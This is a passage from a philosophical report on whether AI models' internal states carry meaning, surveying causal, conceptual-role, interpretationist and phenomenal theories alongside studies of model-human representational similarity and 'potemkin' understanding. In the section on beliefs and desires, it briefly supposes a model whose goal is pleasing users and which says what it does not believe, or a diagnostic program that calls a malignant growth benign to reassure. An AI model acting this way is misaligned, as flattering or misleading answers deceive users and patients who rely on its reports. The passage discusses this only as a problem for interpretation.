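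Links to the world offer a more direct answer. If heat on a sensor activates the state for "hot", the line can no longer be reversed, and the distances fix the other three words. More complicated arrangements need more links. In a space of *d* dimensions, exact distances to *d* + 1 suitably placed points are enough to fix the position of any other point. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that about 100 dimensions capture most of the structure that language models share with vision models, although the language models' vectors have between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. About a hundred links could therefore fix much of this shared structure, if the distances agreed exactly.

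The relations among a language model's concepts don't exactly match those among things in the world, but experiments suggest that a few links between the two are enough to align much of the rest. Piantadosi and Hill cite a finding by Abdou and colleagues that a model trained only on text recovers much of the geometry of colour, giving similar vectors to colours that look similar to people. They also cite Patel and Pavlick, who found that a language model needed only a few examples to align its structure with the real one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the directions inside language and vision models that most increase their tendency to produce a given word or category. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately lines up the two sets of directions. When the researchers rotated a word's vector from a text-only model and added it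 to the representation of one image region inside a model that handles both text and images, the second model changed its report of what was in that region.

These results support a mixed theory, on which a few causal links anchor a network of relations and the relations determine the rest of the content. They don't support the view that relations alone determine content, because the researchers supplied the links. A diagnostic program that processes scans has its own causal links, whereas a model trained only on text has at most indirect ones, through the human speakers who use its words.

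### Holism and the comparison of contents

Even an anchored network faces the problem of holism. If a word's meaning depends on all its connections, changing one of them threatens to change every meaning in the system. Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a certain drug shrinks tumours. They connect "tumour" with different conclusions, so they would mean different things by the word, and also by "drug", "shrink" and everything connected with those. Without shared content, they would not really be disagreeing about tumours.

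Holism would make this report's question trivial. If two systems A and B differed in a single belief, E(A) and E(B) would have no members in common. A machine that differed from us in one belief would therefore have contents that we lack, but so would any neighbour who differed from us in one belief. None of these systems would be richer than another, because a richer system has to include the other's contents.

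A defender of conceptual roles could say that only some connections fix meaning. Perhaps "tumour" must be connected with "growth" but not with any particular drug. The defender then needs a principled way to separate connections that are part of a word's meaning from mere beliefs about the world, and many philosophers are wary of this division because of Quine's doubts about it. Alternatively, the defender could give up exact sameness of meaning and say that two doctors mean roughly the same thing because their networks of connections are largely alike. This replaces the sharp definition of richness with something researchers can measure.

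### Comparing the concepts of people and models

Representational similarity compares two systems through their tables of pairwise distances. We present the same *n* items to both, record the distance between every pair of items in each system, and calculate the correlation between the two lists of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances:

r = corr(D_A, D_B).

The six distances between the four temperature words are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1. Suppose a second system places the words at 0, 1, 3 and 4, leaving a wider gap in the middle. Its distances, in the same order, are 1, 3, 4, 2, 3 and 1, and the correlation between the two sets is 0.94. The method doesn't require the two systems to have the same number of dimensions or be made of the same material, so it works for brains and questionnaires as well as for neural networks. It also gives a perfect score of 1 to a system that reverses the order of the words,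 with hot in the place of cold and cold in the place of hot.

Du and colleagues (2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) used a related method to study how models organise 1,854 natural objects. They repeatedly gave models three objects and asked which was the odd one out. They used 4.7 million of these choices to derive 66 dimensions that accounted for the models' judgements. The dimensions were largely interpretable, and the objects clustered much as they do in people's judgements. This is good evidence that models and people organise objects in similar ways, though the list contained only objects that people already recognise and name.

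Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, asked which parts of a concept can be learned without bodily experience. They compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings from two large surveys. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features not tied to the senses or the body, such as how pleasant something is. They were less close on sensory features, and least close on movement features, such as how much an action involves the hands. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features. If conceptual role includes connections with perception and action, text seems to convey some parts of that role much better than others.

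Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, studied how things are arranged within a category. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychological experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. People rate an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash, for example. They extracted vectors for these items from more than 40 models and clustered the vectors with a standard algorithm. They then measured how closely the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times its size.

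The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the vectors for items such as "robin" were to the vectors for their categories, such as "bird", and compared the results with people's ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. This test uses the model's starting vectors for isolated words, so it may underestimate what the model can do with those words in context. A model could answer correctly that robins are more typical birds than penguins even if its starting vector for "robin" were no closer to the one for "bird" than its vector for "penguin" was.

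Shani and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, that models compress information aggressively while people preserve nuance. They score a set of categories by adding two quantities, and lower scores are better:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their category).

The first term is the number of bits an item's category gives about the item's identity. For example, eight items in two categories of four give log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit. The second term measures how spread out each category is. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters the researchers tried.

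The comparison favours the models because the clustering algorithm forms groups that keep the spread of a model's vectors low, and the second term improves the score when that spread is low. The human categories "fruit" and "furniture" weren't designed to fit those vectors. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that human concepts contain something that models discard. The weak correlations with typicality are better evidence of a difference, but they don't show whether the models' arrangement is poorer than ours or merely different.

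### Whether models converge on one structure

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. On this view, pictures and captions are like different shadows of the same world, and larger models come closer to representing the world itself.

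Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world. Consider a learner that has to tell things that occur together from things that don't. With enough data, the inner product of its vectors for *a* and *b*, which is the sum of the products of their entries, approaches

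log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant.

If "biopsy" appears in 1 per cent of passages but in 8 per cent of those containing "tumour", the first term is log 8, or about 2.1. Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Pictures then occur together as often as the matching captions do, so a vision model and a language model will learn the same table of inner products.

Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". So they also tested real models, using 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. They found the ten nearest neighbours of each image inside a vision model, and of each caption inside a language model. The score is the average proportion of neighbours that the two lists share. Better language models tended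 to have higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave it open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences.

Later work suggests that the agreement is real but limited. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some measures give positive scores even to unrelated vectors, and that these scores rise when the vectors have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each provide 900 chances to get a high score by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled scores rarely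 exceeded. If that level is 0.2, for example, a score of 0.3 becomes (0.3 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.125.

After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

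Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that vision and language models agree only roughly, even about which items are nearest neighbours. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a set of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million items, the score for agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same kind of test. Agreement between vision and language stayed stable when the researchers enlarged the neighbourhood so that it always contained 1 per cent of the items.

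Longer captions didn't close the gap. In another test, Koepke and colleagues used descriptions of up to 500 words, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between the full tables of distances remained at 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. The researchers describe vision and language models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular animal perceives it.

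They also found that, with the original Wikipedia captions, newer language models did not continue the trend of similarity to vision models rising with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* attributes much of this to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between 21 language models' scores on a test of general knowledge and their similarity to a vision model was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the captions to a tenth of their length. Similarity did not correlate significantly with ability at mathematical problems. Vision and language models shared more than 30% of their neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. These results support the trend but not the stronger hypothesis, because the tests again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, a coarse comparison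 in which Koepke and colleagues also find agreement.

A high similarity score may not reflect anything the models have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.612 on one measure among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models with random parameters averaged 0.864. Networks with similar designs can process the same inputs in similar ways without having learned any concepts.

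### What similarity implies for richness

If machines and people organise the world in similar ways, that counts against the idea that machines' contents are wholly alien. Models that separate animals from vehicles and fruit from furniture, as people do, have at least a rough counterpart for many of our concepts, provided their states have content at all. We could start from those counterparts when interpreting the models' other states. The evidence supports this rough match for models trained on human text and on pictures that people took.

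It doesn't follow that every capable system must think as we do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that models share structure from the claims that they are growing more alike and that their shared structure is becoming more accurate. Only claims like the last two would suggest that all good representations converge. Huh and colleagues mention that developers often aim for human-like systems, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also restrict their argument to systems that perform many tasks. A program that only predicts protein structures might use a representation that has little in common with any other, so their hypothesis applies least to some of the systems most likely to have alien content.

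Shared structure doesn't determine what that structure represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this criticism of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and connects it to the problem of the frog whose state might mean "fly or bee". Two networks could have perfectly matching structures because both track stripes left by a scanner rather than the tumours that appear with them.

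We also can't use a similarity score to determine which of two systems is richer, because correlating A's distances with B's gives the same result as correlating B's with A's. The score may also barely change when one system has an additional concept. Suppose a pathologist and a program examine 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a growth that the pathologist regards as a single kind. The program divides it into two kinds, with ten scans each, and otherwise they agree about everything. The two systems then differ on only 100 of the 499,500 pairs of scans, or about 0.02 per cent. Unless the program puts the two kinds enormously far apart, the correlation will be very close to 1, even though the program may have a concept that no pathologist has.

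A low score is just as hard to interpret. The vision model groups cars by pose and the language model groups them by make, but English has words for both properties. The choice of items also limits these comparisons. Tests that use captions or word lists can include only things that somebody has described or named, so they might miss a state that responds to something outside human vocabulary.

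## Content fixed by the best interpretation of behaviour

Interpretationists think that the interpretation that makes best sense of a system's behaviour determines what the system means and believes. A traveller who wants to know what a stranger's words mean has to work from what he says and does, and on this view there is nothing further for her to discover. A diagnostic program would mean "malignant" by one of its labels if that reading made the best sense of how the program uses the label.

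### Radical interpretation

Donald Davidson (1973) and David Lewis (1974) each wrote a paper called "Radical Interpretation" about interpreting someone without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of what the person believes.

Davidson's interpreter begins by noting which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances. She can often tell that someone accepts a sentence before she knows what it means. In Davidson's example, Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. His acceptance depends both on what the sentence means and on what he believes about the weather, so the interpreter has one observation and two unknowns. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. She assumes that Kurt's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by her own standards, and works out the meanings on that assumption. The result should be a theory with a finite number of rules that gives the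 truth conditions of every sentence Kurt could utter, such as:

"Es regnet" is true when Kurt says it at time t if and only if it is raining near Kurt at t.

She can then use the theory to identify his mistakes. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" because a sprinkler is wetting the window, he has a false belief about the weather.

Lewis's procedure has a larger input: every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain. The output is a list of Karl's beliefs and desires and the truth conditions of his sentences. It should give Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have if we had had his evidence and upbringing. Those beliefs and desires should make sense of his actions, and he should usually say what he believes. Lewis meant the procedure to explain how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind, and he didn't expect anyone to carry it out.

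Charity alone is not enough to choose an interpretation. Suppose a diagnostic program prints "K7" for 200 growths, of which 190 are malignant and ten harmless. If "K7" means "harmless", ten of the printouts are true, and if it means "malignant", 190 are. But if it means "malignant, or one of these ten harmless growths", all 200 are true. An interpreter who only maximised truth would choose this reading and never find a mistake, just as a frog's state can't be wrong if it means "fly or bee". Lewis later argued that a good interpretation also favours natural properties over contrived ones. With that constraint, "K7" means "malignant" and the program has made ten mistakes.

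Daniel Dennett bases his version on prediction. We can predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or its program, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the position and will do what makes sense given both. Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can predict this way, reliably and in detail, has beliefs and desires. A thermostat meets this condition in a minimal way, and Dennett sees the difference between it and a person as one of degree.

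### Beliefs, desires and intentions in language models

People already interpret chatbots in this way. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a reasonable default. If a pen-pal's letters would persuade us that their writer had a mind, we need a special reason not to conclude the same about a machine that writes such letters. They limit this claim to states we can understand in undemanding terms, such as knowledge, belief and desire, and urge more caution about conscious experience.

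Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and add assumptions about how mental states depend on one another. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, without relying on a theory such as functionalism. A sceptic will object that "understands" is the description in dispute. But sceptics also make mistakes, such as the redescription fallacy, which Cappelen and Dever compare to inferring that Michael Jordan is *just* a basketball player because he is a basketball player.

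Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) starts from existing theories of belief and applies them to language models. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. On their view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Its intentions are its plans for reaching them. A model could therefore contain states that represent the world and still lack beliefs, if its behaviour were too disorganised to interpret as the pursuit of any goal.

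Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system that only produces text can still do enough to be interpreted, because a person who could act only through text could obviously have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. A version of ChatGPT that had already played the responder tended to make higher offers when it became the proposer. Coding agents, language models with access to tools such as editors and file systems, provide richer evidence. They write a plan, carry it out over many steps, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as believing that the code contains an error and intending to fix it.

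Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts from a blank slate, and training may have produced a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first seems weak, since managers often set employees' goals too. The second applies less to agents that keep notes between sessions. The third is related to the problem they consider potentially the most serious: a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. An interpreter may therefore need to attribute different goals to the same model in different conversations.

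Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps there is one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. The second reply is risky because almost any output fits some combination of belief and desire. A program that calls a malignant growth benign might believe the growth is benign and want to inform us, or know it is malignant and want to reassure us. To choose between these readings, we would need to see whether one of them predicts what the program does when reassurance doesn't matter. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether such models have beliefs and desires remains an open question.

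Sentences might have content even if the answer to this question is no. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton holds that language models have no beliefs or intentions but still take part in linguistic practice. When a model prints "The capital of France is Paris", readers can infer that Paris is in France, and the model adjusts if someone corrects it. Leighton distinguishes responding to norms in this way from owning them, which would mean treating one's claims as commitments. Davidson couldn't so easily accept content without belief, because his interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together.

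### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Charity works on people partly because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this precise. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that takes a piece of text, such as a poem, and returns 1 if it is a valid instance of the concept and 0 if it isn't. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

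if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A definition often serves as a keystone. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will define it wrongly and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. But a system whose interpretation falls outside F_h could answer every question in the keystone set S correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when it needed one, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

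They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then set three kinds of task:

- Classification: decide whether an example is an instance of the concept. The models were wrong about 27.5 per cent of the time. The published rate is 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.
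- Generation: produce an instance that meets certain constraints. The models failed 40 per cent of the time.
- Editing: change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance. The models again failed 40 per cent of the time.

These are high rates for systems that can recite the definitions, but they don't show that people would do better. Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group and judged only qualitatively that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. Some tasks also test more than the concept, such as writing a slant rhyme about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". For the psychological biases, the correct answer was the majority verdict of three psychologists on a Reddit post, and experts can disagree.

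Some failures may also have nothing to do with the ability being tested. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of models struggling to count the *r*s in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to its letters. The mistake is then more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. The same explanation could apply to failures with syllables and rhymes, but is unlikely to apply to failures in game theory.

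Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether a definition was too easy a keystone. They required correct classifications as well, then checked whether the model got ten further questions right. The stricter keystones made only a modest difference. However, getting all ten right is a demanding standard. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each question right would meet it only about 35 per cent of the time.

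An interpreter needs to know what kind of mistakes the models make. A model might consistently use "haiku" for something slightly different from haikus, and a better interpretation could then remove the apparent errors. Or its uses might conflict, so that no interpretation makes sense of them all. To find out, the researchers had models produce examples or non-examples of a concept and then, in a separate query, classify what they had produced. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in about 32 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1's conflicted in only 2 per cent, although it misclassified about 24 per cent of the examples in the main test. DeepSeek-R1 might have had a stable concept that differed from ours, or it might have produced examples that were easy to classify. The case for an unfamiliar concept would be much stronger if someone could state the concept and use it to predict which poems the model would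 misclassify. Until then, it makes more sense to say that the model means haiku by "haiku" and often misclassifies poems.

Work from 2026 suggests that related gaps persist, but it doesn't update the potemkin rate. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether the answers of ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were consistent with their earlier output on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had given a valid example and 0.60 when they had listed several. In one case, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and then answered that the line did not have all of them.

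A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models were also more likely to reproduce medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. This held only between models, since consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it within a single model.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares recognising what a character in a story knows or believes with using that information to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4 per cent on the first task and 27.5 per cent on the second. Across models, the gap on that benchmark ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points, but on another it never exceeded 8.5 points. The researchers could close part of the gap, which suggests that the models had some relevant competence they weren't using.

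Even the ability to recognise a definition can be unreliable. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 78 cases in which both of the reasoning models tested accepted a falsified definition that at least one simpler model rejected. In one of these definitions, a standby component takes over when a failure occurs, with no requirement that the failure be in the primary component. The reasoning models supplied the missing condition. A charitable human reader might well do the same, so this example is weak evidence of an alien understanding. In other cases, a model identified the problem in its reasoning but still accepted the definition.

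Nobody appears to have rerun the 2025 benchmark on newer models, so its error rates apply only to the seven models it tested. The more recent results also vary too much between tasks to show whether language models in general understand the concepts they define.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981, Ned Block described a lookup-table machine that could pass every behavioural test and still seem to understand nothing. There are only finitely many strings someone could type in an hour, so in principle programmers could write a sensible reply for every point in every possible hour-long conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply. It would converse as well as its programmers, but they would have done all the thinking. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processes that produce it.

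Some would accept that Block's machine has a mind. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that the right architecture of inputs and outputs is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it. This seems to imply that Block's machine has a mind, provided that its table covers everything a mind like ours would do. Others would add a constraint on inner processes to the theory of interpretation. Lewis's version could include one, because his interpreter starts from every physical fact about Karl. An interpretationist like Dennett could also point out that nobody could build the table, so in practice success in a long conversation remains good evidence of something better than a lookup table.

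Current models are far too small to be tables of this kind. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 3 gigabytes, which is not nearly enough to list every possible ten-word sequence. Millière and Buckner note that models memorise some of their training text word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount.

Experiments on small networks show that training can produce something other than a lookup table. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network memorised its training examples, so it answered all of them correctly but did badly on new sums. With much more training, it acquired a general method, did well on new sums, and lost the parts that stored the memorised answers. In another experiment, researchers trained Othello-GPT only on games that began with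 three of the four possible opening moves. It did equally well on games that began with the fourth, for which a lookup table built from the training games would have had no entries.

This rules out a literal table, but a system could still succeed without much understanding in less extreme ways. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who thinks that models do well on cases similar to their training examples but don't generalise reliably beyond them. There is evidence that small changes to a task can make performance collapse, which supports this view for at least some abilities.

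Much of the disagreement comes from using "understanding" in two senses. In the first, understanding is reliable use, so a system understands "haiku" if it defines, recognises and writes haikus correctly in a wide range of cases. In the second, it is having the right inner organisation, such as a state that represents syllable patterns and guides all three activities. Block's machine understands in the first sense but not the second. A model that notices an error in its reasoning and then ignores it may have some understanding in the second sense without having it in the first. The potemkin results are direct evidence only about use. Evidence about organisation has to come from probes and interventions, which Goldstein and Levinstein think should eventually make belief easier to establish for philosophers who identify it with a certain kind of inner state.

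### Whether the interpreter has to be human

Davidson's interpreter states what Kurt's sentences mean in her own language. If that is how content gets fixed, and people are the interpreters, a machine can't mean anything that people can't state. In the notation used earlier,

E(machine) ⊆ E(interpreter).

The interpreter can still learn, for instance by adopting "K7" as a word, just as, on a causal theory, a pathologist could borrow a label's reference. The machine might then have had a richer vocabulary than ours, but only until we caught up.

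Lewis's version doesn't impose the same limit. The physical facts determine which interpretation is best, whether or not anyone can work it out or put it into words, so the ideal interpreter need not be human. However, his principle of charity refers to us, since Karl should be interpreted as believing what we would believe in his place. It is hard to say what we would believe in the place of a system that had processed a billion scans and nothing else. If we replace "what we would believe" with "what it would be reasonable to believe on that evidence", the procedure doesn't restrict the contents to those people can state.

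It would be hard to show that a machine had such content. Suppose the best interpretation in English predicts 90 per cent of a diagnostic program's recommendations, while a second program predicts 99 per cent of them. The English interpretation may miss part of what the first program means. But the second program may only have modelled the first one's circuits, without interpreting it. To tell the difference, we would have to understand the second program's interpretation. Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a language that nobody like us could translate, and on his view there would then be no further content to find.

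## Whether meaning depends on conscious experience

A doctor looks at a scan and sees a dark patch near the top left. A diagnostic program processes the same scan, and one of its states responds to the patch. The doctor's perceptual state and the program's state might have similar causes, both might be products of learning, and both might be best interpreted as having the content "dark patch, top left". But there is something it is like for the doctor to see the patch, while the program may have no experience at all. Philosophers call this felt side of mental life phenomenal consciousness.

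Causal, teleological, conceptual role and interpretationist theories are all accounts of functional content, which, unlike phenomenal content, doesn't require conscious experience. If all content depends on experience, the states of a program without experience have no meaning of their own, however well it detects tumours or talks about them.

Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject what they call separatism, a view many philosophers used to hold. On this view, pains and itches have a feel but aren't about anything, while beliefs and desires are about things but have no feel of their own.

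### The phenomenal intentionality theory

On the phenomenal intentionality theory, consciousness is the source of content. Someone who has a visual experience as of a red cube represents a red cube just by having that experience, with no need for anyone to interpret it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), revised in 2026, calls states like this phenomenal intentional states and distinguishes three claims about them:

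- Strong: all intentional states are phenomenal intentional states. David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Angela Mendelovici have defended versions of this. Kriegel (2013) adds that Galen Strawson sometimes seems committed to it, and that Franz Brentano plausibly held it in the nineteenth century.
- Moderate: all intentional states either are phenomenal intentional states or get their content at least partly from them. Most supporters of the theory hold this view, including John Searle, Brian Loar, Terence Horgan, John Tienson, Uriah Kriegel and Adam Pautz.
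- Weak: some intentional states are phenomenal intentional states. Charles Siewert and David Chalmers accept this, as do many philosophers who explain consciousness in terms of representation.

The weak claim is compatible with machines having meanings, because it allows other states to have content unrelated to experience. The moderate claim casts doubt on whether machines can have meanings, but it allows unfelt states to derive their content from felt ones, much as words may get their meanings from speakers' intentions.

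### How experience presents the world

Horgan and Tienson give the example of seeing a red pen on a table with a chair behind it. You experience the red as belonging to the pen, and the pen as being in front of the chair. The experience is hard to describe without mentioning objects and their positions. They also claim that conscious thoughts have a feel that we can't separate from their content. For example, there is something it is like to wonder whether to cook meatloaf for dinner.

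They then imagine two creatures that have exactly the same experiences throughout their lives. We can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. The two creatures share many perceptual contents, because their experiences present the same scenes.
2. They therefore share beliefs about what they perceive, since their experiences include feelings of accepting some contents and rejecting others.
3. Thoughts about other matters have a feel too, so the creatures also share many beliefs that go beyond perception.

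The third step is the most controversial, because it requires thinking to have a feel beyond the images and inner speech that accompany it. Horgan and Tienson support it with sentences such as "Visiting relatives can be boring". It can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay, and switching between the readings seems to change the experience while the words stay the same. Sceptics reply that the change is in the mental images. That reply is harder to make in Mendelovici's case. A figure with a thousand sides and one with a million both look like circles, so someone who mistakenly calls the first a "megagon" may have the same images and inner speech as someone who correctly uses the word for the second. Any remaining difference in experience would have to come from the thought, but it isn't obvious that there is one.

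By contrast, Robert Wilson reports having the same thought twice with different experiences. The first time he thought that George Bush was president, he had images of a televised speech. A little later he had the same thought but noticed nothing distinctly Bush-like in his experience. Supporters of the theory can accept this if different experiences can give rise to the same content. But Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that nobody has established that experience and content vary together in the way the theory requires, and they doubt that experience determines any content beyond that of perception.

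Even if the argument works, it supports only the weak claim that experience is one source of content. To show that it is the only source, supporters argue that nothing else is sufficient for content. They find it mysterious why playing a certain functional role should make a state represent anything, but they can't conceive of someone having a reddish experience without representing redness. Someone who already accepts a functional theory is unlikely to share the first intuition.

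### Whether only experience makes content determinate

Another argument for the theory starts from how precise our thoughts are. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so the two have much the same causal connections with our thoughts. Yet we seem able to think about rabbits without thinking about their parts.

Saul Kripke's example comes from arithmetic. Define an operation called "quus" by

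x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose a girl has never added a number as large as 57, so all her past answers fit both addition and quus. The correct answer to "68 plus 57" is 125 if she means addition by "plus", and 5 if she means quus. She would no doubt say 125. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add, so her dispositions don't obviously settle what she means either.

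Horgan, Graham and others conclude that only experience can make the difference. On their view, thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about undetached rabbit parts, and this feel determines the thought's content. This again requires thought to have a rich feel of its own. What the girl experiences when she thinks "plus" would also have to settle the right answers to infinitely many sums she has never considered, and it is hard to see how a momentary experience could do that.

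Pautz, who supports the moderate theory, has a different objection. The argument assumes that our thoughts have determinate contents and that the physical facts don't determine them. If experience determines them, the physical facts can't determine experience, since they would then determine the contents too. So anyone who accepts the argument has to accept dualism about consciousness, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical. A physicalist will conclude instead that some physical fact, perhaps a history of selection, determines the contents, or that our thoughts are less determinate than they seem.

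If the argument did succeed, a machine without experience might still have a rough kind of content. One of its states might be about either tumours or the stripes that a scanner leaves beside them, with no fact settling which. The machine then couldn't represent that there was a tumour without a stripe, as any pathologist can.

### Beliefs and perceptions that nobody feels

A doctor who is fast asleep still believes that smoking causes cancer. Supporters of the strong theory deny that she is in any state with content. According to Strawson, she is merely disposed to have conscious thoughts with that content. Searle holds that the disposition itself has content, and he defends this with what he calls the connection principle:

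1. Every intentional state represents its object in a particular way. Thinking about Superman differs from thinking about Clark Kent, although they are the same man.
2. No unconscious physical or functional fact can determine which way this is. Only conscious states, or dispositions to have them, represent things in a particular way.
3. So every intentional state is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

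The second premise is doubtful. A hospital program might keep two records for one patient, "bed 9" and "case 4417", and respond to them differently because nothing links them. The program would seem to represent one person in two ways without having any experience. Robert Van Gulick objects that Searle builds consciousness into his notion of a way of representing, and that his argument fails otherwise. Martin Davies suggests that Searle may be right about one kind of intentionality, but that cognitive science also studies another kind that doesn't depend on consciousness.

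Dispositions can also give the wrong content. Christopher Peacocke objects that someone might never have sexist conscious thoughts but consistently behave in sexist ways. We would naturally say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs, even though he isn't disposed to have the corresponding conscious thoughts. Kriegel's version of the theory can handle this case. He holds that an unfelt state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter would ascribe that content to it. The interpreter is perfectly rational and knows all the facts, including those about experience, except the derived contents that the interpretation is supposed to settle.

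A broader objection is that much mental activity is unconscious but still seems to be about something. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the theory a "nonstarter" as a general account for this reason. Psychologists attribute content to visual processes that guide a hand towards a cup and to unconscious representations of grammar. In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex can often identify objects they say they can't see.

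Searle denies that unconscious states have content unless they could give rise to conscious ones. Mendelovici, along with Graham, Horgan and Tienson, points out that this needn't conflict with cognitive science, because everyone can agree on what unconscious states do and track, and that treating them as representations is useful. But this agreement makes the dispute look partly verbal, and a functionalist could say that a machine's states have everything cognitive science requires.

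Alternatively, the states might be conscious in a way that we don't notice. Masi (2024) suggests in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* that people with blindsight might have experiences that they can't report or that fade immediately. This could be true, but it makes the theory much harder to test. If people can have experiences that they sincerely deny, a machine's denial that it feels anything is also weak evidence that it feels nothing.

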